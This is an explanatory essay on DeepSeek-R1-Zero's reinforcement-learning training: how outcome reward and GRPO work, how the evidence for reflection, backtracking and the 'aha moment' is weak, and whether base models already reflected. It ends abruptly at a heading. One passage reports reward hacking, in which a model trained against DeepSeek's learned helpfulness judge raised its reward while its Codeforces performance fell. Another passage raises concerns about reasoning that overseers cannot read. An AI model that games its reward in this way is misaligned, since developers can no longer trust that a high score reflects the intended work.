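# DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning behaviours as evidence of what outcome reward shapes

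## How was R1-Zero trained, and what could its reward see?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and rewarded only correct final answers and the right format. During training, the model's responses grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier steps, changes of approach and, occasionally, a mixture of English and Chinese. This training included no examples of such reasoning to copy. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Nature version of DeepSeek's report, concluded that a model with the right incentives develops "advanced problem-solving strategies" on its own.

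Many readers drew the same conclusion, and the method spread. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, wrote in a year-end review excerpted by Willison (2025) that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers had become a major new stage in making language models, and that models "spontaneously develop" reasoning-like strategies under it. This description combines several claims. Where a behaviour came from is a different question from what made it more frequent, and answering both would not show whether the behaviour improves answers or serves some goal of the model's own. Separating these claims requires knowing what went into the training run and what the reward depended on.

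### The starting model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model has had only the first phase of training, pretraining, in which developers adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next token of existing text. R1-Zero's base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, with a good deal of mathematics and code.

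A base model continues text, which doesn't always mean answering a question. It may well follow one exam question with another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave six base models 500 mathematics problems with no surrounding text and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each output was an attempt to answer. DeepSeek-V3-Base produced the fewest attempts, and they called it a "nearly pure base model".

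A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. Writing this text helps because each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can use intermediate results in later computation. A common way to improve such reasoning had been supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on worked solutions from people or other models. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, an approach researchers call zero RL. Guo and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, partly because human solutions often omit explicit reflection and verification.

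### A reward for the answer alone

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. R1-Zero had an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the steps that led to it. This signal is sparse. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out, pretraining gives a signal on every token, whereas here the model must write a whole solution, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens long, to get one.

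A model that never succeeds learns nothing from such a signal. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Patel about an OpenAI project that tried to train an agent to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse before there were capable language models to build on. Random clicking earned too little reward for the agent to learn from. Liu and colleagues likewise note that zero RL has nothing to reinforce if the base model cannot produce even one correct response. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already produce some. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's average single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of the run to 77.9% by the end.

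DeepSeek computed the reward by adding the results of two rules with equal weight. The accuracy rule checked the final answer. In mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with a reference answer and award 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A compiler and a set of test cases checked solutions to programming contest problems. Science questions were multiple-choice, and the logic puzzles had answers that a program could verify. The format rule rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in opening and closing tags.

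DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine, so the reward never depended on whether an argument was sound. A faulty derivation that ended in the right number received the same reward as a valid one, and a blind guess on a science question with four to eight options had a 12.5% to 25% chance of being right.

The exact mix of problems is uncertain. Zvi, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, quoted a complaint that the original paper contained almost nothing about the training environments. The supplement to the Nature version lists 80,000 prompts: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which amounted to 1.6 passes through the data and so implies a set of about 208,000 questions. The list may describe R1's training data rather than R1-Zero's.

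### What "unprompted" means

DeepSeek put every training question into the same short template, which reads like the start of a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the template, DeepSeek specified that the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then provides the answer, with each part inside its own pair of tags.

This wording gets a base model to answer instead of continuing the text, and Liu and colleagues found that it raised the share of questions that DeepSeek-V3-Base tried to answer. But they also found that the same template can lower scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a much smaller base model from another developer, averaged 0.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with the template and 38.2% without it. The format rule may also have had side effects. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correctness in training, on the ground that format rewards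 can hinder exploration.

R1-Zero's behaviours arose unprompted only in the sense that its reinforcement learning included no instructions to produce them and no demonstrations of them. The template contains an instruction to reason before answering, but none to check the work, backtrack, try a second method or write at length. Guo and colleagues kept it bare on purpose so that they could observe what the training did by itself. No worked solution, whether by a person or a model, served as a target at this stage. However, the pretraining text contained a great deal of written reasoning, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages held many answers from OpenAI's models.

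### The scale of the run

Training lasted 10,400 steps, each of which updated the model's parameters once. Each step used 512 responses, 16 to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million in total. The model generated 8,192 responses at a time, and the software split them into 16 batches, one per step. By the last batch, the model had therefore been updated 15 times since generating those responses. The maximum response length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 from step 8,200 onwards.

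DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, which comes to roughly $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure covers the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's cost table omits the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, without which there would have been no correct responses to reward.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

R1-Zero was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually of similar size, to predict from a partial response how much reward is still to come. This network adds memory and compute, and the prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO avoids the second network by sampling several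 responses to the same question and scoring each against the rest of its group.

In the form that Guo and colleagues give, training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right],$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}.$$

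Here *q* is a question, *o*ᵢ is the *i*-th of *G* responses to it (*G* = 16 in this run), and 𝔼 is an average over questions and sampled responses. θ is the model's current parameters, and π_θ(*o*ᵢ | *q*) is the probability the model assigns to the response with those parameters. π_θold is the slightly older version of the model that generated the responses. The ratio ρᵢ therefore starts at 1 and changes as the updates make a response more or less probable. *A*ᵢ is the advantage, which determines whether the updates push the response's probability up or down, and how strongly.

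The clip function keeps the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that one batch of responses cannot change the model too much. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, which lets a good response become eleven times as probable before the limit applies. The settings they list for R1-Zero do not include ε.

The final term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. DeepSeek estimates the distance as *x* − log *x* − 1, where *x* is the probability of the response under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The penalty's weight, β, was small (0.001), and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. After the first 400 steps, the objective no longer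 compared the model with DeepSeek-V3-Base, so its writing could gradually drift far from the base model's.

The advantage compares a response's reward *r*ᵢ with those of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Take a group of eight responses, two of them correct. All eight have the right tags, so the format reward is equal for all and drops out. The accuracy rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

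The fewer correct answers there are in a group, the more strongly each one is reinforced. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. If all eight were correct, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the group's rewards would not change the model.

### Equal credit for every token

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is their sum. At the first update on a fresh lot, when the ratio is still 1, a response contributes to the change in the parameters in proportion to

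$$A_i\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t}),$$

where *o*ᵢ,ₜ is the *t*-th token, *o*ᵢ,<ₜ is everything the model wrote before it, and ∇_θ is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm fastest. A single number, *A*ᵢ, multiplies every term. *DeepSeekMath*, which writes the objective token by token and divides by the length of the response (a detail that matters for how long responses grow), likewise sets the advantage of all tokens in a response to the same value. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) includes the same observation for rewards of 0 and 1.

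In the example, suppose that one of the two correct responses contains the substitution that cracked the problem, a paragraph restating the question, a check of a step that was already right, and a sentence in Chinese. Every token of all four gets +1.73. Suppose also that one of the six wrong responses contains a sharp and accurate check, followed by a slip in arithmetic. The check gets −0.58, and so does the slip. (The actual shift in a token's probability also depends on how probable it was before, since training can do little for a token that was nearly certain.)

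The net effect on a habit depends on how often it appears in correct and wrong responses. If sentences in Chinese turn up in one of the two correct responses and three of the six wrong ones, the pushes cancel: 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 is about zero. If they turn up in both correct responses and the same three wrong ones, the total is about +1.73, and such sentences become more likely. Outcome reward responds to this association between a kind of text and right answers, whether or not the text helped produce them. Over millions of responses, chance associations should mostly average out. A habit that helps should keep its advantage, but so should one that merely tends to accompany it. A rise in some behaviour during training is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the behaviour was useful.

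DeepSeek had already explored an alternative, process supervision, in *DeepSeekMath*. There, a trained model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps from that point on. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) later added credit for individual steps to GRPO. On two small Qwen models, this method gave higher accuracy than plain GRPO with substantially shorter reasoning, which fits the suspicion that giving every token the same credit preserves text the answer did not need.

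### Why DeepSeek avoided a learned judge

Scoring the steps, or anything that a simple rule cannot check, normally requires a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict how good a response is. DeepSeek did not use one for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues had observed that reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model being trained exploits flaws in the reward to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Retraining the reward model to fix those flaws would have taken more computing power and complicated the training process.

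DeepSeek's published example comes from its work on R1. For ordinary requests, such as writing and factual questions, DeepSeek trained a judge of helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, had compared. When DeepSeek trained a model against this judge for about 700 steps, the reward rose while the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell. This is only indirect evidence about the judge of mathematical reasoning that R1-Zero would have needed, but it makes the preference for plain rules understandable. Using rules also meant that no person or model judged R1-Zero's chain of thought, so apart from the tags, how the reasoning read did not affect the reward.

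### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained R1, the model most people used, differently. It began with thousands of chains of thought, many of them R1-Zero's own, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a conversational style. It fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on these before any reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning that followed added a language consistency reward, the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. A second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, and a last round of reinforcement learning added the reward models for helpfulness and safety.

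R1's chatty, first-person deliberation is therefore poor evidence of what outcome reward does. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1's "I" came from the rewritten examples. DeepSeek states in the supplement that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", and warns that users may trust these patterns more than is warranted.

R1-Zero interested people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, largely because its reward left so much unmeasured. Safety teams read chains of thought for signs of dangerous behaviour, which works only while a person can follow them. In January 2025 Billy Perrigo reported in Time the worry that rewarding correct answers, however incomprehensible the reasoning, could eventually produce systems whose reasoning nobody can read. Sam Bowman, who leads a research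 department at the AI company Anthropic, told him that if the industry gave up legibility, "We would be forfeiting an ability that we might otherwise have had". Others were more concerned with the self-correction, which looked to them like a goal-directed search, and wondered whether training on outcomes had begun to produce models with objectives of their own. The training rules do not by themselves support either fear, because a reward that does not measure readability does not necessarily discourage it, and rewarding right answers does not necessarily give a model the goal of producing them.

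## Which behaviours appeared during training?

*DeepSeek-R1*, the January 2025 preprint, plots R1-Zero's accuracy and response length during training and quotes an excerpt from one response. In the supplement to the Nature version that September, Guo and colleagues added scores by difficulty level, counts of certain words and a comparison with the base model. There is good evidence for some of the changes in behaviour but little for others, including those that made R1-Zero famous.

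### Accuracy

DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on AIME 2024 by sampling 16 responses to each question and averaging their accuracy. Accuracy starts at 15.6% in both the preprint and the Nature version, but ends at 71.0% in the preprint and 77.9% in Nature, a difference of about two problems on a test of thirty. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, also rose between versions, from 73.3% to 75.8%, while several other scores stayed the same. In both versions, the final AIME score is well above the human entrants' average of 37.8%.

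The model could do somewhat more than its score on single attempts suggests. When DeepSeek took 64 responses per question and kept the most common answer, the score reported in the preprint rose from 71.0% to 86.7%, or 26 problems out of 30.

The gains were largest on hard problems. MATH is an older collection of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. On levels 1 to 3, accuracy quickly reached 0.90 to 0.95 and then stayed there. Level 4 rose from about 0.78 to 0.95, and level 5 from about 0.55 to 0.90. (Small differences between levels mean little. Only 43 of the 500 test problems are level 1, so one or two failures move that score by several points.)

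Some of R1-Zero's improvement could come from memory. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that you cannot tell from a fixed set of problems whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may have leaked into the training data. Memory is a less likely explanation for the score on the 2024 Chinese national high-school mathematics olympiad, because the base model's pretraining data ends before that contest. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, against 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, so the improvement in mathematics looks real, whatever caused it.

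### Response length

The preprint plots the average length of R1-Zero's responses to its training questions over the run, and describes growth from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Response length can be measured directly, without judging what the text means.

DeepSeek claims more than the length curve shows. The preprint calls length "thinking time" and describes its growth as an "intrinsic development", not the result of external adjustments. But DeepSeek made at least one such adjustment when it doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, although a limit only affects responses long enough to reach it. More importantly, longer text is not necessarily better reasoning. DeepSeek had earlier tried the same kind of training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses also grew longer but became repetitive, and the models' AIME scores did not improve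 meaningfully. The training algorithm can also lengthen responses for reasons that have little to do with thinking.

### Counting reflective words

Self-reflection is text in which a model questions, checks or revises what it has just written. To track it, Guo and colleagues asked three experts for words that signal reflection and merged their answers into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The combined count of these words rose gradually during training and ended at five to seven times its starting level.

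The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

These numbers are the main quantitative evidence that R1-Zero came to reflect more, but they are weaker than they look, partly because they don't appear to account for response length. The plotted totals run into the thousands, which suggests they are raw counts and not rates. If an early response has 500 tokens and two reflective words, and a late one has 5,000 tokens and twelve, the count has risen sixfold but the rate has fallen from 4 per thousand tokens to 2.4. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, which could easily be more than a sevenfold increase. In that case, reflective words became a smaller share of what the model wrote.

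The words are also ambiguous. A solution may "evaluate" an integral or discuss the "error" of an estimate, and "but" and "however" occur in almost any argument. "Wait" is a clearer signal, but it contributed little to the total, judging by the plots, whose scales end at 1,400 for "wait" and 14,000 for all the words combined. The list also misses a lot of reflection. A model can verify a solution by substituting it back into the equation without using the word "verify", and reflection written in Chinese would not be counted.

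Even a perfect count of reflective passages would not measure their effects. A check that catches an error counts the same as one that confirms a correct step, or one that the model produces routinely and then doesn't use. Kambhampati also doubts that the text corresponds to the steps of the model's processing at all.

The late rise of "wait" suggests that something changed. It may have been a new kind of checking, as DeepSeek believes, or a new word for something the model already did, since the combined count had been climbing well before. The spikes also begin close to the point where DeepSeek raised the length limit, and we cannot tell from a single run whether the timing would repeat. The model did not need "wait" for its early gains on the easier MATH problems, whatever the word contributed later.

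### The "aha moment"

The most quoted evidence comes from one response by an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions, when *a* > 1, of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x.$$

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and arrives at

$$x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0.$$

After a passage that DeepSeek cut, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It proposes re-evaluating the problem step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The excerpt ends without an answer.

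The algebra before the interruption contains no visible error, but this is a sensible place to stop and check, because squaring an equation can introduce false solutions. The quartic factors into (*x*² − *x* − *a*)(*x*² + *x* + 1 − *a*). Its four roots are all real and add up to zero, but only one of them, (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2, satisfies the original equation. A solver who added up all four would wrongly answer 0. The model may have been about to avoid this mistake, or it may have just repeated the derivation. The second attempt retraces the first as far as the excerpt goes.

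The preprint uses "aha moment" both for this passage and for a phase of training in which the model learns to give problems more thought by reconsidering its approach. One transcript cannot establish that such a phase occurred. DeepSeek selected it as an interesting example, so it shows only that R1-Zero could produce such a passage. Measuring how common these passages were, and how often they corrected an answer, would require a sample of responses not chosen for being striking.

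### How good is the evidence for each behaviour?

Readers usually take the four best-known behaviours as a package, but what DeepSeek published about them varies a great deal.

| Behaviour | What DeepSeek published | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | Average length on training questions over the run | Measured curve |
| Self-verification | Counts of ten words, among them "verify" and "check" | Word count |
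| Backtracking | The aha transcript and general descriptions; "wait" and "retry" are in the word list | Anecdote, with slight support from the word count |
| Language mixing | A description of the problem in R1-Zero | Anecdote |

Guo and colleagues also plotted language mixing over training, but for a different model. This 7-billion-parameter model had already learned from worked reasoning examples, and when it was trained without a language consistency reward, the share of its text in the target language gradually fell. That makes a similar drift in R1-Zero believable, but it doesn't show how often R1-Zero mixed languages, when it began to, or why.

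Of these behaviours, backtracking has the weakest evidence relative to its reputation. A passage backtracks only if it abandons one line of work and takes up another, and none of the ten words shows this by itself. For example, "but" may introduce a change of approach or only a qualification.

### What did not improve

Guo and colleagues also compared R1-Zero with its base model, with DeepSeek-V3 and with R1. The scores below are percentages. The comparison includes no AIME score for the base model, so the one below is the starting point of the training curve.

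| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | – | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions about form) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | – | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |
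| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | – | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |

R1-Zero matched or nearly matched R1 in mathematics and science, and beat it on GPQA Diamond. General knowledge barely changed from the base model's level. Instruction following got worse. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a response has the form the user asked for, R1-Zero scored 12 points below the base model, which had no training in following instructions. One possible reason is that the reward gave no credit for following instructions beyond the required format.

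The programming results show how narrow the gains could be. R1-Zero did better than about 80% of human competitors on Codeforces but scored only 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, roughly a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's score. DeepSeek had the model submit its Aider-Polyglot changes as edits to existing code, so some of the failures may have been due to formatting. R1-Zero also did poorly as an assistant. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares answers to ordinary requests, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0.

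R1 recovered on all three tests after supervised fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes R1's IF-Eval score to instruction-following data in the last stages of training. The losses in R1-Zero were therefore not permanent damage to the base model's abilities. They still make it hard to describe the run as a general rise in intelligence, because R1-Zero became considerably worse at following instructions even as it became much better at problems with checkable answers.

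### DeepSeek's interpretation

The preprint enthusiastically describes reflection and the exploration of alternative approaches as behaviours that "arise spontaneously" from the model's interaction with its training environment. DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model after peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), but kept its conclusion that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop advanced strategies by itself.

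In another supporting experiment, Guo and colleagues applied the same approach to Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model released in August 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out a month later, so Qwen2-Math-7B could not have picked up o1's style of reasoning from the web. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the developer's instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. These results are decent evidence that outcome reward can raise accuracy without o1-style text to imitate. They are less clearly evidence that the model developed strategies, as Guo and colleagues take them to be, because the scores don't show how it reached its answers.

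In the same supplement, Guo and colleagues give a more modest account. They write that DeepSeek-V3-Base could generate plausible candidate solutions because its pretraining text included written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could "identify and optimize high-quality outputs" from these candidates. On this description, the training mainly filters what the base model already produces. DeepSeek's headline claim that the model developed its strategies by itself is stronger. It requires that the strategies were missing or much less developed in the base model, and that they contributed to the improvement in its answers.

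## Were the behaviours already in the base model?

One way to test DeepSeek's claim that R1-Zero developed its strategies by itself is to look at base models before any reinforcement learning. If they already check their work and change approach, those behaviours did not originate in reinforcement learning, although it may have made them much more common.

### Reflection before any training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Sea AI Lab in Singapore ran this test within weeks of R1-Zero's release and reported it in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They gave 500 problems from the MATH training set to base models from several developers. They sampled eight responses to each problem at each of ten temperatures, for a total of 40,000 responses per model. (At higher temperatures, a model picks unlikely tokens more often.) Then they searched the responses for phrases such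 as "recheck", "rethink" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because it doesn't reliably indicate reflection.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found reflective phrases in every model family they tested except Meta's Llama 3, and the phrases were more common at higher temperatures. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models produced the most. Most early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5, so the reflection they reported may not have come from reinforcement learning. One of these projects had published an example of self-correction after training, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected itself on the same question without any reinforcement learning.

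The pilot study did not include R1-Zero's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In March, Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's template. They report "a decent amount" of self-reflection and print three excerpts. In the first, on Pascal's triangle, the model writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. In the second, it fails to find a valid solution and proposes to verify the conditions again. In the third, it writes "Aha!" to introduce a trigonometric identity it is about to use, but doesn't revise anything.

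Liu and colleagues combined two methods to count such passages. They searched responses for fifteen phrases, including "double-check", "reconsider" and "think again". This search can flag routine work as reflection, as when a model plans to increase a number and "check again" until an equation holds. They also asked GPT-4o-mini whether each response contained self-reflection, with or without such phrases, but it made mistakes too. For example, it labelled as reflective a solution that only stepped down from 496 to the next multiple of 4. They therefore cross-checked the two methods, and counted a question if at least one of its eight responses qualified.

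Searching for a strict list of phrases also misses some reflection. The Pascal's triangle passage, as printed, contains none of the fifteen phrases. The results for Llama depended on the list too. The pilot study found no reflective phrases in Llama-3.1-8B, but the March paper reports that Llama models often wrote "think again".

### What a low rate can refute

Counting by question makes reflection look more common than it is. If a model reflects in a fraction *p* of its responses, the chance that at least one of eight responses does so is

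$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

*From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pretrained model spontaneously self-reflects at a rate of about 0.6% on a set of 500 MATH problems. At that rate, eight attempts per question would produce at least one instance of reflection on 4.7% of questions, or about 23 of the 500. At a rate of 5%, a third of the questions would count. Counting every question with at least one such attempt is a reasonable way to find out whether a behaviour exists, but it is a poor measure of how often the behaviour occurs.

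DeepSeek-V3-Base could already write "wait", question its approach and start again. This refutes the strongest reading of DeepSeek's results, that reinforcement learning created self-reflection from nothing. But R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model when Liu and colleagues ran it on the same problems, and a change from occasional to routine checking could matter a great deal. The base models' reflections were also not necessarily good. In one small Qwen model, most reflective phrases appeared in responses that ended with the wrong answer.

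A rare behaviour can be common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 512 responses, so a behaviour that occurs in 0.6% of responses would appear in about three of them, and in about 50 of each batch of 8,192 that the model generated. If those responses were right more often than others to the same question, the updates would make the behaviour more likely. A behaviour that started at one in a billion responses would probably never have appeared in the run's 5.3 million, unless updates to the model had made it more likely.

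A base model may also represent more than its output shows. *From Emergence to Control* found that pretrained models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, differ between reflective and non-reflective contexts. So the models represent the distinction even though they seldom reflect, but this doesn't mean that they would reflect at the right times.

All these rates depend on who or what labels the text. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to label 60 sentences from a base model and from the same model after reinforcement learning, without telling them which model each sentence came from. From the experts' labels, they estimated that the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. Labels from one language model instead gave a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while those from a second gave results close to the experts'. Liu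 and colleagues' phrase list should catch some errors of this kind, but claims about base models that rest only on a language model's labels need more caution.

### How reflective text got into the base model

Pretraining text is the obvious source of any reasoning behaviours already in the base model. Guo and colleagues say DeepSeek did not deliberately add model-generated text to DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data, but they accept that some of the web pages in it contained answers from OpenAI models, and that the base model may have picked up abilities indirectly from those answers.

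These answers are unlikely to explain the reflection. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so they must have come from earlier chat models. Guo and colleagues write that non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o rarely reflect, backtrack or try alternative approaches. A better explanation is probably text in which people correct themselves, such as a forum thread where someone posts a faulty solution and then returns to fix it.

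In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 randomly chosen documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text. Verification and backtracking were infrequent even there. However, a small fraction of the base model's 14.8 trillion training tokens can still be a lot of text.

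DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B addresses a narrower worry, that base models had absorbed o1's style of reasoning from the web. This base model was released before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's outputs. After reinforcement learning, it still scored well above the developer's instruction-tuned version on AIME. Guo and colleagues do not report the base model's own scores, or how often it checked its work or backtracked before or after training. A model that specialises in mathematics could have learned self-correction from people's writing, and the pilot study found many reflective phrases in the responses of its successor, Qwen2.5-Math.

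*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) provides more direct evidence that ordinary text can teach self-correction. Researchers at the company Essential AI tested 40 published pretraining checkpoints, copies of a model saved at various points in training, from the open OLMo-2 family. They gave each checkpoint questions from six datasets, with a worked solution to each question that contained a deliberate error. They added "Wait," at the end and let the model continue. After 198 billion tokens of pretraining, a small fraction of the total, a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued one "Wait," with "we forgot the cow!" In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, the model reached the right answer at least once.

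A harder version used the models' own faulty solutions to questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. The models succeeded at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. Essential AI's researchers were surprised to find so much explicit self-reflection in models trained on ordinary web text.

Their bar was low, since one success was enough and some of the datasets with planted errors contained more than 8,000 questions. They also counted any correct answer as reflection, even if the response never mentioned the error, so a model could pass by ignoring the faulty solution. But the trend is harder to dismiss, because models also acknowledged mistakes in words more often as pretraining went on. On a set of grade-school problems, models overcame some errors without the "Wait,", although adding it raised their accuracy.

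These experiments measure whether a model can complete a correction that someone else has started. Kou and colleagues found that the OLMo-2 7B base model writes "wait" on its own only about once in 6,000 tokens. Pretraining can evidently teach a model to correct errors without making it likely to look for them.

### Where "wait" came from

Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through 120 models and checkpoints. They collected 18 models that they or other groups had trained by zero RL from base models that hardly ever used the word. The training raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 models "wait" remained below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. One of the 17, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% accuracy (the base model did badly with the prompt template used) to 91.4%, and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.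 "Hmm", "hold on" and similar openings did not take its place.

The exception was General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" about once in 434,000 tokens, and the trained model about once in 3,400, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that this behaviour was latent in the base model, whose pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. They could not confirm that this data contained the output of reasoning models.

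Most models that use the word often learned it from training data. Fine-tuning on chains of thought from reasoning models introduced it in 13 of 14 models whose base lacked it. OLMo-3 learned it during mid-training, a later stage of next-token training on more selective data. That data included chains of thought, and the word's rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens before any reinforcement learning.

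Reinforcement learning then made the word more or less frequent depending on the recipe. The OLMo-3 developers' zero RL raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13 per thousand tokens, but a different recipe applied to the same base model slightly lowered it. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues instilled the habit by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions full of sentences starting with "Wait". After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, "wait" had disappeared and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Outcome reward does not necessarily preserve a habit, even one that is frequent in the starting model.

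R1-Zero fits this pattern only loosely. Its base model could write "wait", as the Pascal's triangle excerpt shows, but Guo and colleagues found that the word was nearly absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. Training may have amplified a behaviour that was rare in the base model, or R1-Zero may be another exception to the pattern. The models in Kou and colleagues' study had at most 32 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion, and a shorter training run could have ended before any such spike.

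Kou and colleagues also point out that a model can reflect without writing "wait", so their results are more about where the word comes from than where checking comes from. The results still make newer replications harder to interpret. All four Qwen3.5 base models they tested already write "wait" about once or twice per thousand tokens, so finding the word in one of them after zero RL would show very little about what the reward had created.

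### Changing the starting point

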